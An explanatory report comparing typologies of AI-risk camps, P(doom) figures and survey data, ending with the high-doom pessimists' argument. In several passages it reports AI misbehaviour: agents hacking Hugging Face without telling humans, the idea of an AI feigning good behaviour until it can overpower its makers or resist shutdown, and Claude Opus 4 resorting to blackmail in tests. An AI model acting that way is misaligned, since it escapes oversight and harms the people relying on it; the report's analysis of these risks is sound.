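# Typologies of AI Risk Worldviews: The Camps, Their Beliefs and the Survey Evidence

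## What the camps disagree about, and what a typology claims

The people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect it to end human life within decades, while others expect a useful technology that brings the same kinds of accidents and profiteering as earlier ones. Journalists, scholars and people in the debate often sort the participants into camps, with names such as "doomers", "accelerationists" and "AI ethicists". Such a scheme is called a typology. It divides the people in a debate into a small number of groups, each with characteristic beliefs.

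### The spread of P(doom)

Insiders often state their position as a single number, P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a figure of 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, while TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999%. The TechRadar article puts Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. Most of the well-known figures fall between Yampolskiy and LeCun. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's prize, says 10% to 20%, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI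 company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

LeCun told TIME in 2024 that the claim of an existential risk was "preposterous", and he still held that view in October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). By then the argument had reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in September and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios pointed out that people inside a laboratory may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while the public hears it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

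These numbers are much less reliable than they look. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people define "doom" differently and often leave out the time horizon. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy for his probability, Yampolskiy first asked about the time frame, and Fridman chose a hundred years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Hinton's estimates show how much the terms matter. He has called 10% within a decade not unreasonable (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*) and has also given 10% to 20% within three decades (The Conversation, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). His personal estimate is more than 50% (If Anyone Builds It, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*), and the 10% to 20% range is roughly what remains after he allows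 for colleagues who worry less. Hinton himself says that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Some estimates of AI risk also include a guess about politics. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, says that the 60% chance he gives survival consists largely of "we can pause". His risk estimate would presumably be higher if he thought a pause impossible, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.

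Two people can hold nearly the same P(doom) for very different reasons, even if the term is carefully defined. Suppose that catastrophe requires three things: very powerful AI arrives, it has goals of its own, and nobody corrects it in time. A person who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the steps before it, ends up at 12.5%. Another person might give the same steps 90%, 15% and 90%, which comes to about 12%. These two would disagree about each step and about which research to fund. To sort people by what they believe, it helps to look at their estimate for each step.

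### Superintelligence, alignment, misalignment and misuse

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant a system that can do whatever a person can do, but the meaning has shifted. Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had begun to use AGI to mean superintelligence, and Field defined AGI for his survey as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, which is well beyond what an average person can do. One feared route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster than people can follow.

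Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is a problem because developers build modern systems by training a neural network until its behavior looks right, rather than by writing out its goals line by line. They then have to hope that the behavior carries over to situations they never tried. It is also unclear whose goals count. Yampolskiy complains that "what we want" might refer to a system's creator, its owner or humanity as a whole, and that humanity agrees on very little.

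An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It is often hard to tell whether an accident is a case of misalignment. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. Some observers saw this as an early case of AI slipping out of control. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun thinks that the agents did what their designers had built them to do, and that OpenAI had run them in an environment it had not properly isolated.

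Misuse is when a person uses a capable AI to do harm, such as designing a virus or attacking a power grid. This can happen without any fault in the AI's goals, and aligning the AI better with its user does not prevent it and could make it worse. People ordinarily use "doom" to cover both misuse and loss of control, so two people who quote the same P(doom) may fear different events.

### Five questions

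Most of the dispute comes down to five yes-or-no questions:

1. Will AI far above human ability arrive within about two decades?
2. Will it act on goals its developers did not choose?
3. Can developers find and fix its failures by trial and error?
4. Do present harms deserve priority over future catastrophe?
5. Should the law slow development?

Field's survey gives a rough idea of how evenly experts split on some of these questions. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered, so the percentages are only indicative, and AI has changed a great deal since he published them in 2025. On AGI's arrival, 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Question 1 concerns what exists in the laboratory, not how fast the rest of the world changes. Scott Alexander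 makes this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he puts a 50% chance on a gap of less than ten years between AGI and its spread through society. So someone can answer yes to question 1 and still expect offices and hospitals to look familiar for some time.

The question about goals is conditional on superintelligence arriving, so someone who doubts that it will can still answer. Field found that 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% thought that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. Even if the answer to question 2 is no, AI could still be dangerous because people could misuse it.

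Question 3, on trial and error, probably matters more than its wording suggests, because the answer determines whether developers can recover from early mistakes and learn from them. Yampolskiy draws a contrast with ordinary computer security. If a thief hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card, but with a superintelligence "we don't get a second chance". Fridman objected that systems improve in increments, which should let developers practise on weaker ones. Yampolskiy replied that developers have never made any system fully safe at its own level of capability, and that more capable systems do more damage when they fail. LeCun, by contrast, thinks better security engineering would have prevented the recent incidents. In Field's sample, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

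Question 4 is partly about values. Present harms include biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage from data centers. A person could accept a real chance of extinction and still put these harms first because they are certain and already have victims. Question 4 requires a ranking because money and political attention are limited, though many people would rather not give one. Attitudes to catastrophe are also less neatly divided than the public quarrel suggests. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

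Question 5 is about what governments should do, and the possible answers go well beyond yes and no. Bernie Sanders, the US senator, wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, argues for light regulation and no slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. A vote for a modest licensing law would count as a yes on this question if the law slowed AI development at all.

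### What a typology asserts

Yampolskiy expects AI that nobody can control, thinks there will be no second chance to get it right, and wants development abandoned. LeCun told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that this technological revolution is not qualitatively different from earlier ones. He thinks good engineering will deal with accidents, and worries that large companies will bend regulation to keep out competitors. Each man's answers fit together, so anyone who knew only Yampolskiy's view of trial and error could have guessed his view of further development. A set of answers that fits together in this way, and supposedly defines a camp, is a package.

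Views on AI risk don't logically have to come in packages. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 (2⁵) combinations of answers. Dividing people into six camps, each defined by one complete set of answers, amounts to claiming that most people hold one of those six combinations. If people answered each question by tossing a coin, about 19% (6 in 32) would fit a camp. The further the real share is above 19%, the more informative the typology is.

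A typology can go wrong in two ways. People might be scattered over the whole table, so that knowing someone's view of the arrival date tells you little about their view of the law. Or nearly everyone might sit somewhere on a single line from unworried to very worried, in which case P(doom) would be enough to describe them and six camps would be unnecessary. Field found two clusters of correlated beliefs in his sample, which he labels AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". That is some evidence that answers go together, but it hardly shows six groups, though a survey of a hundred people might well miss a small camp.

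A typology can also fit people too easily if it leaves some of a camp's answers blank. A camp with no fixed view on one of the five questions covers two combinations of answers instead of one, and a camp with no fixed view on two questions covers four. Six non-overlapping camps that each left two answers blank would cover 24 of the 32 combinations, so 75% of people who answered by tossing a coin would belong to a camp. It therefore matters a lot how many of the five answers a camp's description specifies.

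Some clustering would also appear without any camps. A person who thinks superintelligence is a century away has less reason to want a law against it, so consistency alone will tend to make them answer no to both questions 1 and 5. Answers that go together without such a reason are more interesting. For example, it isn't obvious why somebody's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive should predict how much they care about biased hiring software. If it does, shared institutions, friends and reading are plausible causes, and the word "camp" starts to be justified.

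### Beliefs, policy wishes and social membership

Typologies differ in what they sort by. Some sort people by belief, meaning what they think will happen and why. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a fairly pure example. It sorts public figures into four categories, from "tractable" to "near-certain", based on their reasoning about whether external controls on AI can suffice, rather than on their p(doom) estimates alone.

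A typology can also sort people by policy, meaning what they want governments or companies to do, which groups them differently. In September 2026 Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, appeared at the same conference in Washington to call for significant restrictions on AI. Both want development slowed. But Bannon has been vocal about jobs, child safety, the political power of technology firms and threats to traditional values, and he would cut China off from American AI, whereas Sanders would negotiate a treaty with it. Anyone sorting by policy has to decide how much of this detail to ignore.

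The remaining basis is social membership, meaning who funds, employs, reads and marries whom. The guide by Texas Public Radio uses it to distinguish "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, from "safetyists". According to the guide, effective altruists generally fund work on AI safety, while safetyists carry it out and campaign for regulation. The two groups could still agree on all five questions. People associated with the same movement can also disagree widely. The same guide counts Eliezer Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist and describes Amodei as aligned with the movement. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Amodei runs one of the leading companies racing to build more powerful AI, although he too called for a slower pace in September 2026.

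Typologies cause confusion when they sort people on one basis and readers draw conclusions about another. If someone gives money to an effective altruist fund, readers can infer something about the donor's friends, and perhaps a little about the donor's P(doom).

### The six camps

Six camps recur, under various names, in accounts of the debate:

- High-doom pessimists think that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill or disempower humanity.
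- Moderate alignment researchers take AI catastrophe to be a serious risk that work on present kinds of systems can reduce.
- Iterative deployers, most of whom work at AI companies, hold that developers make advanced AI safe by releasing it in steps and correcting its faults.
- Normal-technology skeptics expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control.
- Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard restriction as the main danger, and their best-known current is effective accelerationism, or e/acc.
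- AI ethics critics put present harms and concentrated corporate power first and distrust talk of extinction.

Even these one-line descriptions sort people by different criteria. Beliefs about the future define the pessimists and the skeptics, policy preferences largely define the accelerationists, and the description of the iterative deployers includes where they work. The descriptions also omit some beliefs. The one for high-doom pessimists includes no date for superintelligence, and the one for moderate alignment researchers doesn't specify whether they think the law should slow development. Bannon, who has a firm view on the law and his own motives for holding it, doesn't fit comfortably into any of the six camps.

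## The main naming schemes and how they draw their lines

Few of the people in these camps chose the names they go by. "Doomer" is older than the argument about AI and was already common by 2008 on internet forums whose members expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, now uses the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to dismiss calls for more safety, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. "Boomers" and "zoomers" are puns on the names of generations. "AI safety" has also changed its meaning. It used to cover practical problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*.

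Press guides to the factions began to appear in the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Semafor published *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) on March 31. ITPro Today, in a guide that also followed the letter, warned that the groups were "fairly fluid" and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions. That warning has held up, since several later schemes use the same word for different sets of people.

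### Two camps

The simplest scheme divides people into doomers and boomers, or boosters, by how seriously they take the risk of catastrophe. This is roughly a split between high and low P(doom). The Economist used "doomers" and "boomers" in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) puts Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, at one pole and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who calls that nonsense, at the other.

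This leaves out people like Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job co-leading Google's AI ethics team after pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. She rejects both the talk of extinction and the industry's promises. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that boosters and doomers are less distinct than they look, because both claim the technology is immensely powerful. That view still divides people into two camps, but puts Amodei and Huang in the same one.

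Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a different two-way split in his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*. He divided people who worry about alignment into Orthodox and Reform, after two branches of Judaism. The Orthodox expect an AI to conceal its aims until it is strong enough to win, so they think experiments on weaker systems teach us little. Reform thinkers, including Aaronson, expect dangerous systems to fail visibly before they succeed. They want to learn from experiments on existing models, and they worry more about people misusing AI. The two camps disagree about whether alignment can be solved by trial and error, and they correspond roughly to the groups this report calls high-doom pessimists and moderate alignment researchers. The scheme leaves out people who think the whole alignment problem is a fantasy.

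### Three camps

Another scheme roughly keeps Aaronson's distinction and adds the people he left out, dividing experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, usually because they believe general intelligence has a "secret sauce" that an AI either has or lacks. In their view, an AI that acquired it would quickly become far more capable than people, and alignment methods tested on earlier systems would stop working. Worriers think catastrophe is possible for various reasons, including misuse and loss of control over the economy. Dismissers think the risk of extinction should play no part in policy.

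These three camps overlap in their P(doom) estimates, so they can't be read simply as high, medium and low. Doomers often give more than 95%, while worriers give anything from below 0.1% to above 90%. Doomers are set apart mostly by their confidence in a particular picture of how intelligence works. Worriers also disagree about what to do. Some want to push ahead with advanced AI because they think alignment research needs it, and others call that reckless.

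The dismissers have even less in common, agreeing on one policy question and almost nothing else. One dismisser might think that dangerous AI is very far away, another that the change will be gradual enough for society to adapt, and another that alignment will turn out to be easy. Others think the proposed remedies would do more harm than the risks they are meant to reduce, or that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. A few wouldn't much mind if AI replaced us.

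In the summer of 2023 several writers used a different set of three camps, with a separate one for critics of AI's present harms. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who was firmly negative about the industry. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023), gives a more detailed version that sorts people by their greatest worry. Doomers fear that AI will end the world, realists fear what powerful people will do with AI, and boosters fear that panic and regulation will deprive us of its benefits.

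The post discusses the Munk Debate, a public debate in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The post describes LeCun and Mitchell as each sounding persuasive, but their arguments as hard to fit together. LeCun, whom it reads as a booster, talked about AI's vast potential and treated its problems as technical obstacles. Mitchell, whom it reads as a realist, doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and worried about job losses and disinformation.

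According to the post, almost every important issue sets one camp against the other two:

- Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, against the boosters.
- Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, against the doomers.
- Boosters and doomers agree that AGI is a real possibility within a few years, against the realists.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because three camps that answer a yes-or-no question and don't all agree must split two against one. The claim that each camp is the odd one out on some question is more interesting, because it could easily have been false.

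These three questions allow eight combinations of answers. Two make little sense, because nobody can worry about extinction and deny that AI poses serious risks. The scheme uses three of the other six. It leaves out the view that AI is neither close to AGI nor very risky, which is similar to that of the normal-technology skeptics. When asked who might hold this view, one commenter on the post answered that such people exist but are easy to overlook, because they find AI less important and so take less part in the debate.

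Another commenter pointed out a more serious gap. The AI company heads Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) say publicly that AI might be catastrophic but are still keen to build it. They would answer all three questions the same way as Yudkowsky, so telling them apart from him requires a fourth question, about how hard the catastrophe is to prevent. The post's author agreed and suggested there might be two kinds of booster, those who think the danger is unlikely and those who think it is real but will be solved.

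The author also had trouble naming the middle camp. The name had to be short, convey that near-term harm comes first, and not offend the people it described. "Realist" was the least bad candidate, though a commenter objected that it implies the camp is right.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divide the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. Doomsayers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, talk about safety and extinction. Reformers, including Gebru, talk about ethics or integrity and point to racist policing, biased hiring software and badly paid workers in Kenya. Warriors talk about national security, competition with China and economic advantage. Schneier and Sanders sort people by their language because they think it reveals their motives.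 They see the debate as a contest over "control and power" and side largely with the reformers.

Schneier and Sanders's three groups differ from the three in the LessWrong scheme. The LessWrong author counts Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind as realists, alongside Gebru, because they too fear what powerful people will do with AI. But the powerful people Kitchen and Lind have in mind are foreign adversaries, notably China, and Schneier and Sanders assign worries about China to the warriors.

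I find the warriors the hardest of their factions to defend as a camp—

it holds people who want opposite things. Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are there because they asked for rules that would be expensive for start-ups to follow. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, is there because he wanted to accelerate. Motives are also hard to observe. Altman signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, as The New York Times records, which on his words alone would make him a doomsayer.

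Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, give the most academic version. They describe three "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff for the shared visions of a desirable future that a society attaches to its technology. Their three groups are existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, and they chose the groups for their distinct assessments of risk. They then read one text from each:

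- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded
- Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the three texts on four points: the future each author hopes for or fears, who wins and loses, the role of science, and how much people can still change. MIRI wants a global "off switch", Andreessen wants markets free of interference, and DAIR wants affected communities to have a say and a right to refuse harmful systems. Most surprisingly, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy.

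The study shows that three coherent positions exist in the manifestos, but not how many people hold them. Using manifestos also makes the differences look as sharp as possible, because people write them to take a side. The texts are not fully comparable, since DAIR's is largely about how to do research, including paying participants for their labor, and its view of AI risk therefore takes more interpretation than MIRI's. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the analysis a snapshot and leave a comprehensive taxonomy to others.

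### Hoffman and Beato's four types

*Superagency*, a book by Hoffman and the technology writer Greg Beato published in January 2025, divides people into doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a talk Hoffman gave at the Wharton business school that month, described zoomers as wanting to hit the gas pedal and bloomers as driving forward while tapping the brakes. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer. The consulting firm McKinsey has since used the scheme to classify employees.

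The types combine two separate things, the outcome a person expects and the speed a person wants.

| Type | Expected outcome | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Possible destruction of humanity | Stop |
| Gloomer | Job loss, disinformation, bias | Unclear: resignation or strict regulation |
| Zoomer | Gains far greater than the risks | As fast as possible |
| Bloomer | Great gains, if developers take care | Forward, with some braking |

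People's expectations about AI's outcome often go together with their preferences about its speed, but the four types leave out people who combine them differently. Someone could expect AI to bring enormous benefits and want a ten-year pause to make sure of them, or expect disaster and still race because they think a less careful rival would otherwise get there first.

Accounts of the gloomers differ. Wharton's account describes them as people who see an inevitable march toward job loss and human displacement, and Bankless, in its piece on *Superagency*, adds that they view this "with resignation". A November 2025 review titled *Superagency* describes them as people who think doomers distract us from near-term risks, and Kirkus Reviews' review of the book says they favor official oversight. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since somebody resigned to the future has little reason to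 lobby for a law. The reviews are probably closer to the book, because they describe its text, whereas Wharton and apparently Bankless were reporting what Hoffman said aloud. The book's introduction doesn't resolve the difference because it doesn't mention the four types.

In *What Could Possibly Go Right*, Hoffman and Beato oppose prohibitions and pauses, arguing that competing countries and companies can't coordinate well enough to enforce them. They recommend releasing AI widely and correcting course along the way. Hoffman also lists his investments and board seats in the industry and concedes that some readers will think they disqualify him. Like Schneier and Sanders's scheme, his comes from someone who belongs to, or at least favors, one of the camps, and that camp comes across as the sensible one.

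### The guides of September 2026

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace prompted new guides to the camps. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), written by the news agency AFP, describes two "warring camps" and "a cautious middle". The doomers include Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky. The accelerationists include Andreessen, Sacks, Huang and LeCun. The middle consists mainly of companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

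AFP classifies people by their public attitude to AI's dangers. It therefore counts Amodei as a doomer even though his company builds some of the most advanced systems in the world, a combination his critics call hypocritical. AFP says it places LeCun among the accelerationists because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger, but that is not the same as wanting AI to go faster. It classifies companies in the middle group differently, by how they handle Washington.

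The New York Times sorted executives by whether they want to slow down, speed up, or do something in the middle. It added a fourth heading, "shifted", for Altman and Elon Musk. None of the other schemes here has a category for people who change their minds. Amodei is the only executive under "slow down". Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing", yet both are in the middle, so the headings seem to reflect a person's record as well as their latest statement.

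The newspaper sorts politicians under different headings, "regulate" and "don't regulate", which affects how borderline cases are classified. Senator John Thune, who wants a "light touch" and guardrails for only the gravest threats, counts as a regulator. Sundar Pichai of Google, who wants guardrails without a slowdown, counts as a moderate. Their positions are close, but the newspaper classifies Thune by his view on regulation and Pichai by his view on how fast AI should develop.

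NPR's guide of the same month, which Texas Public Radio carried, separates effective altruists from safetyists partly by the social group they belong to. It associates both Amodei and Yudkowsky with effective altruism.

### Five people in nine schemes

The table shows where five people fall in each scheme except NPR's. "Implied" means the scheme's description fits the person, although its author doesn't name them there, and a dash means the person has no clear place in it.

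| Scheme | Amodei | LeCun | Yudkowsky | Gebru | Hoffman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers, boosters | Doomer | Booster (implied) | Doomer (implied) | — | Booster (implied) |
| Orthodox, Reform | Reform (implied) | — | Orthodox (implied) | — | — |
| Doomers, worriers, dismissers | Worrier (implied) | Dismisser | Doomer | Dismisser (implied) | — |
| Doomers, realists, boosters | — | Booster | Doomer | Realist | Booster |
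| Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | — | — | Doomsayer (implied) | Reformer | Warrior |
| Three imaginaries | — | — | Existential risk (implied) | Critical AI (implied) | — |
| Doomers, gloomers, zoomers, bloomers | — | — | Doomer (implied) | Gloomer (implied) | Bloomer |
| Doomers, accelerationists, cautious middle | Doomer | Accelerationist | Doomer | — | — |
| Slow down, middle, speed up, shifted | Slow down | — | Slow down (implied) | — | — |

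Yudkowsky is the only person placed in every row. His answers are extreme on nearly every question, so he is easy to classify almost wherever a scheme draws its line.

Amodei is much harder to place. He falls in the same camp as Yudkowsky if people are sorted by their public warnings or the pace of AI development they prefer, but in a different one if the criterion is confidence in doom or the value of experiments. NPR also groups the two together, for a reason unrelated to either man's forecast. AFP and NPR don't really contradict each other about Amodei, because he can be a doomer by his warnings and close to the effective altruists by his associations. Neither label shows that he thinks building advanced AI is compatible with making it safe.

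LeCun and Gebru are both dismissers on whether extinction should influence policy, but they are in opposing camps on what to worry about instead. LeCun fears that regulation will hold AI back, while Gebru fears the companies that own it. A scheme built around extinction will tend to group them together, and a reader who relied on it could badly misjudge how either would respond to a law on biased hiring software.

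The AFP and New York Times guides leave out Gebru, and neither has a heading for people mainly concerned with present harm, although the Times entry for Bernie Sanders, who calls AI a tool of "oligarchs", comes close. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Oldenburg and Papyshev, and the LessWrong author each make people with that concern one of three camps.

The LessWrong author calls Hoffman a booster, Schneier and Sanders call him a warrior, and he calls himself a bloomer. The first two labels rest on his optimism and his opposition to slowing down. In 2023 he said that the answer to our challenges was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it", which sounds more like a zoomer than a bloomer. He might reply that a bloomer can favor speed overall and still slow down in particular cases. Then the difference between a bloomer and a zoomer depends on how often he would actually slow down, and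 the scheme gives no way to measure that.

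## High-doom pessimists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, have made the fullest case that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) for people who already knew the debate. MIRI now hosts it with a newer introduction. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), is for general readers.

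Yudkowsky and Soares make a more limited claim than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. Yudkowsky doesn't think aligning a superintelligence is impossible, and he thinks we could probably do it in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would accept an AI that did something enormously useful with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argues that developers using present techniques are not on course to achieve even that on their first attempt.

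### The argument

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. Greater intelligence would make the AI better at achieving its goals without making those goals more moral. Yudkowsky once assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so in 2000 he helped found MIRI, then under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He had changed his mind by about 2003.

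The second idea, instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different goals would have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems can both use more money and computing power, and being switched off would stop either from pursuing its goal. Either could harm people without hating them, since people use resources and may interfere. An AI that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to overcome human resistance.

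The case for pessimism depends largely on developers being unable to choose an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't because training selects for behavior, and many different motives can produce the same behavior. A page of the book's online resources, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, describes a hypothetical AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about bright colors or about its owner's approving looks. It would paint the barn either way, and the difference would show only in a new situation.

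Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, yet most people don't want as many children as possible. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 to have a million children around the world each born with one of the payer's chromosomes. In genetic terms that is like having about 21,700 children, but 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They advise against taking the poll very seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an unusual group and partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

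Good behavior in training may also disappear once an AI becomes much more capable. Developers can't teach a superintelligence by letting it try to kill them and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects abilities to carry over better than alignment. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which training can detect and fix, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal that produces good behavior in every test. He also expects some problems to appear for the first time in dangerous systems. For instance, an AI can't seriously consider overpowering its makers until it has a realistic chance of succeeding.

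This leads to the argument that developers get only one chance. According to Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book describes the central difficulty as a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, and "after", when it no longer is. Developers can learn from any number of failures before that point, but their methods have to work the first time after it, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky thinks practically all of the danger comes from having only one try. He says that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

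### Concern and near-certainty

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence only give reasons for concern. Orthogonality shows that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but not how likely that is. Instrumental convergence makes bad goals much more dangerous, but people would have little to fear from an AI with good goals.

The claim about training only leaves the AI's goals uncertain. To conclude that those goals would almost certainly be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares also need very few possible goals to be acceptable. They say this is the case, and that even most ways of getting something we care about into an AI's preferences would end badly.

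The one-chance argument can't produce near-certainty of catastrophe by itself either. Suppose each attempt to align a superintelligence has a 10% chance of working. Twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% for a single attempt. But if the first attempt had a 70% chance of working, having only one would leave a 30% risk of catastrophe. That is a terrible risk, but people much more hopeful than Yudkowsky could agree with that estimate. Near-certainty therefore depends on the first attempt having very poor odds. Pessimists expect poor odds because they think that only a small share of possible goals are good and that alignment won't carry over from weak systems to strong ones.

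*IABIED Book Review* says that sophisticated critics most dispute the claim that alignment is difficult, and that the case for halting AI depends on this claim. Lawfare's review adds that the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplies his probabilities for a similar chain of steps, gets a much lower figure.

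Soares's P(doom) is lower than the book's title suggests. In October 2026 he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, but said he didn't think it was inevitable. The two are consistent because the title is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while his estimate also allows for the possibility that nobody builds it within the decade. He told Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that even the title is a warning rather than a certainty. A bus heading for a cliff might be caught by a tree, he argued, but people should stop the bus before debating the odds.

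### Do language models already care about people?

Today's chatbots pose a problem for this argument. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that what humans really value is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. Since then, language models have learned from huge amounts of human writing to discuss moral questions sensibly and to work out what people mean by vague requests. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that getting AI to do what its users intend is "basically happening". It describes today's models as really nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old, even though developers keep training them harder.

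The pessimists reply that understanding people is different from caring about them. They say they never doubted that a superintelligence would know what humans want, as a successful con man does. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but they don't think this helps much, because an AI could have a drive loosely connected to kindness without wanting what we mean by kindness.

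The distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In ordinary use, language models usually act on what they understand. If you ask one for help, it generally tries to help you. Some critics have therefore asked what would count as evidence of caring, short of reading a model's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can do reliably. The models have also learned a lot about human values, which weakens the claim that the subject is too complicated to teach, though it leaves open whether anyone can make an AI care about those values.

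Yudkowsky and Soares suggest looking at unusual situations, where an AI that wants to be helpful might behave differently from one that merely acts helpful. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in tests. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* uses the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company wanted a truth-seeking AI, but Musk admitted that Grok had been too eager to please. It also sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up his opinions on controversial subjects.

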